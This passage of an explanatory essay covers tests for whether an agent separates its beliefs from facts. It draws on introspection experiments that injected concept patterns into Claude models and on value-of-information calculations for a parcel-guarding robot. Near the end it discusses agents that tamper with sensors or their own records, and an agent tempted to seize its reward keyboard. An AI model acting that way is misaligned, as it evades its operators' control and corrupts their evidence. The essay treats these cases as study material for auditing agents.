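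They then looked for the distinction inside the larger models. Given "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red", a model should answer blue when asked what Anna believes and red when asked the cup's actual colour. They copied small parts of the model's internal activity from one story into another. Replacing the part that held the colour changed the answer about the cup about as strongly as the answer about Anna, so this part did not encode whether the colour was a belief or a fact. Another part, active where the model processes the question, determined whether it answered from Anna's belief or from reality.

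This is better evidence of a separation than correct answers alone, but it comes from short stories about a character's beliefs about colours. The parcel robot has to apply the same separation to its own record. Psychologists test this in children by having a child open a sweet tube, find pencils in it, and say what she thought was inside before she opened it. Many three-year-olds say they thought it held pencils.

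The auditor can adapt this for the robot. She removes the parcel while the robot is charging, lets it discover the loss, and asks where its record placed the parcel an hour ago. If the robot answers "gone", it has overwritten the old belief with the new fact and can't learn from its mistake, because it has no memory of making one. If it answers "in the room", it may only have read out an old log entry, so she should also ask how often entries like that one turn out to be wrong and whether this mistake changed the figure.

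### Telling internal states from inputs

A robot that mistakes its forecast for a sighting has lost track of which information came from its sensors. An auditor can test for this by writing "parcel on the table" directly into the robot's memory on some days, without showing the camera anything, and showing the camera a parcel on other days. The robot passes if it can tell her which entries came through the camera.

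*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a version of this test for language models that Anthropic published in October 2025. The researchers first find a pattern of activity in the model's network that corresponds to a concept. They tell the model that they may inject such a "thought", and ask whether it detects one and what it is about. They then add the pattern to the model's activity on every trial except the controls. In one example, they injected the pattern for text in capital letters, and Claude Opus 4.1 reported an injected thought and identified it correctly.

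With the best settings, Opus 4.1 succeeded in roughly a fifth of the trials with an injection, and it rarely reported one on control trials. Other models did worse. Opus 4.1 reported the injection at once, before the concept had affected anything it had written, so it could not have worked out the answer by reading its own words. The paper also reports some ability to distinguish earlier internal states from text in the prompt, which is closer to what the robot needs.

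Suppose that an auditor injects a concept in half of her trials, and that a model reports 20% of the injections and never raises a false alarm. If it reports one, she can be sure that there was one. If it reports nothing, the probability of an injection is still

$$\frac{0.5\times0.8}{0.5\times0.8+0.5\times1}\approx0.44$$

Someone who relied on the model to flag when its beliefs had changed without evidence would miss four cases in five. The absence of a flag is therefore very weak evidence that no such change occurred.

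Deciding what should count as a success is also hard. Injecting a concept makes the model more likely to use the word for it, whether or not the model notices anything unusual. Under the grading rules in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), a model doesn't pass if it denies any injection but mentions its "usual thoughts" about the injected word, or if it claims to detect the object itself instead of a thought about it. These rules are sensible, but they require a grader to judge fine differences in wording.

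Another follow-up, *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026), concludes that the ability does not depend on content. If so, a model may detect that something has disturbed its activity without having reliable access to what the disturbance was about. A comparable robot would have an alarm that sounds whenever someone writes to its chip, but no way to find out which entry changed. The alarm would be useful against thieves, but it would not help the robot distinguish a forecast from a sighting, because nobody has tampered with either.

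These experiments are limited here mainly because an injection is an artificial disturbance from outside, while the dangerous mix-ups come from ordinary operation, as when an agent reads back its own log. An auditor should therefore also plant realistic mistakes. She could remove the source labels from ten entries about the parcel, five from sightings and five from forecasts, and ask the robot to sort them. If it does no better than chance, it depends entirely on the labels, which is acceptable as long as nothing can write a false label.

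People have to tell memories of perceived events from memories of imagined ones without labels, an ability psychologists call reality monitoring. Marcia Johnson and Carol Raye proposed in 1981 that people judge by the character of the memory. A perceived event usually leaves more detail of sight, sound and place, while an imagined one leaves more trace of the effort of imagining it. People make mistakes in both directions. In a 1910 study, Cheves Perky asked people to picture objects on a blank screen while she secretly projected faint images of the same objects, and they mistook the projections for their own imagination.

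A language model may be less able than a person to tell invented tool results from real ones, because the invented ones can be just as detailed.

### Checking when the answer would change the plan

A robot that treats its record as something that could be wrong should check it whenever the expected benefit exceeds the cost, as when it tried the door handle. Decision theorists call that expected benefit the value of information:

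$$\text{value of information}=\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_a U(a,X)\Big]-\max_a\,\mathbb{E}\big[U(a,X)\big]$$

Here $X$ is the parcel's actual position and $U(a,X)$ is the value of action $a$ when the parcel is there. The first term is the robot's expected value if it learns $X$ before acting, and the second is its expected value if it acts on its current information.

Suppose that the record reads "in the room" and that the robot can either stay on guard or go out to search. It can also lift the box first to make sure that the parcel is there. The outcomes have these values:

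| | Parcel in the room | Parcel gone |
|---|---|---|
| Guard | 100 | 0 |
| Search | 40 | 60 |

If the robot gives the record a probability of 0.8, guarding is worth 80 and searching is worth $0.8\times40+0.2\times60=44$. A robot that lifts the box first will guard if the parcel is there and search if it isn't, which is worth $0.8\times100+0.2\times60=92$. Lifting the box is therefore worth up to 12 units of effort. If the robot has a one in ten chance of misreading what it finds, whether or not the parcel is there, this value falls to 6.

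The auditor sets the cost of lifting the box at 5 units and runs the test in three stages:

| What the auditor does | Probability that the record is right | Value of lifting the box | What the robot should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves everything as usual | 0.98 | 1.2 | Guard without lifting it |
| Announces a software fault that made one in five such entries false | 0.8 | 12 | Lift it |
| Announces the same fault, and locks the robot in so that it can't search | 0.8 | 0 | Guard without lifting it |

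The pattern across stages matters more than any single result. A robot that lifts the box at every stage may be following a fixed routine, or it may value information for its own sake, like the knowledge-seeking agent that Ring and Orseau described. A robot that never lifts it may treat the record as the fact, or its goal may be about the record instead of the parcel.

The announcement at the second stage distinguishes this test from an ordinary test of uncertainty. A planner that has a probability for the parcel's position but no variable for its record can still calculate that lifting the box is worth 12 units when the probability is 0.8. But the announcement is about the record, which this planner can't represent, so it will keep using 0.98 and won't lift the box.

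The robot could pass by luck if fault announcements in its training often came just before a parcel went missing, because it would have learned to treat them as a sign of theft. The auditor can rule this out by telling it that the records of a robot in another building have the same fault. A robot that has learned only the association will still lift the box, while one that understands the announcement will ignore it.

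She should also look at what the robot chooses to check. A second look through the same camera takes no effort, but it reveals nothing if the software repeats its mistake. A robot that prefers this check has failed to identify where the fault is. She could tell a language-model agent that a search tool has been returning old copies of documents, then see whether the agent opens the original before editing anything.

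Some checks are harmful in themselves. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020) describes an agent that is unsure whether its reward depends on satisfying its operators or only on the number that someone enters at a keyboard. A purely Bayesian agent would benefit from trying to seize control of the keyboard, because the result would show which model was right. By the value-of-information formula, that experiment could be well worth running. The agent would pass a test that counted only whether it checks its model, even though trying to seize the keyboard would give the engineers good reason to switch it off.

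The paper's alternative is a pessimistic agent, which judges each plan by the worst prediction among the models it considers plausible. One of those models predicts that seizing the keyboard would earn little because it wouldn't satisfy the operators, so the agent leaves it alone. This agent might also refuse to lift the box if one of its models predicted that lifting would damage the parcel. An auditor who sees the agent refuse a harmless check should find out which prediction stopped it before marking the refusal as a failure.

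### Which test detects which confusion

No single test covers all five confusions. The tests are weakest at catching a robot that mistakes a simulation for the real room, because the auditor's tests are themselves staged. She can detect that mistake only if the robot can check whether it is in a simulation and would change its plan based on the answer.

| Confusion | Choice between world and signal | Questions about belief and fact | Planted internal states | Value of checking |
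|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changing the sensor instead of the world | Yes, if the agent knows how to tamper | No | No | Partly: an agent with a goal about the image has little reason to look behind it |
| Changing the belief instead of the world | Yes, if the agent can reach its record | No | Partly: shows whether the agent notices an edited record | Partly: an agent with a goal about its record has no reason to check it |
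| Trusting a plan that works only in the model | No | No | No | Yes, if the auditor knows where the model is wrong |
| Taking its own output for evidence | No | Partly, if the questions are about its own log | Yes, if the planted entries resemble its normal output | Partly, if the doubtful entry is its own forecast |
| Mistaking a simulation for the real environment, or the reverse | No | No | No | Only if the agent can check its setting |
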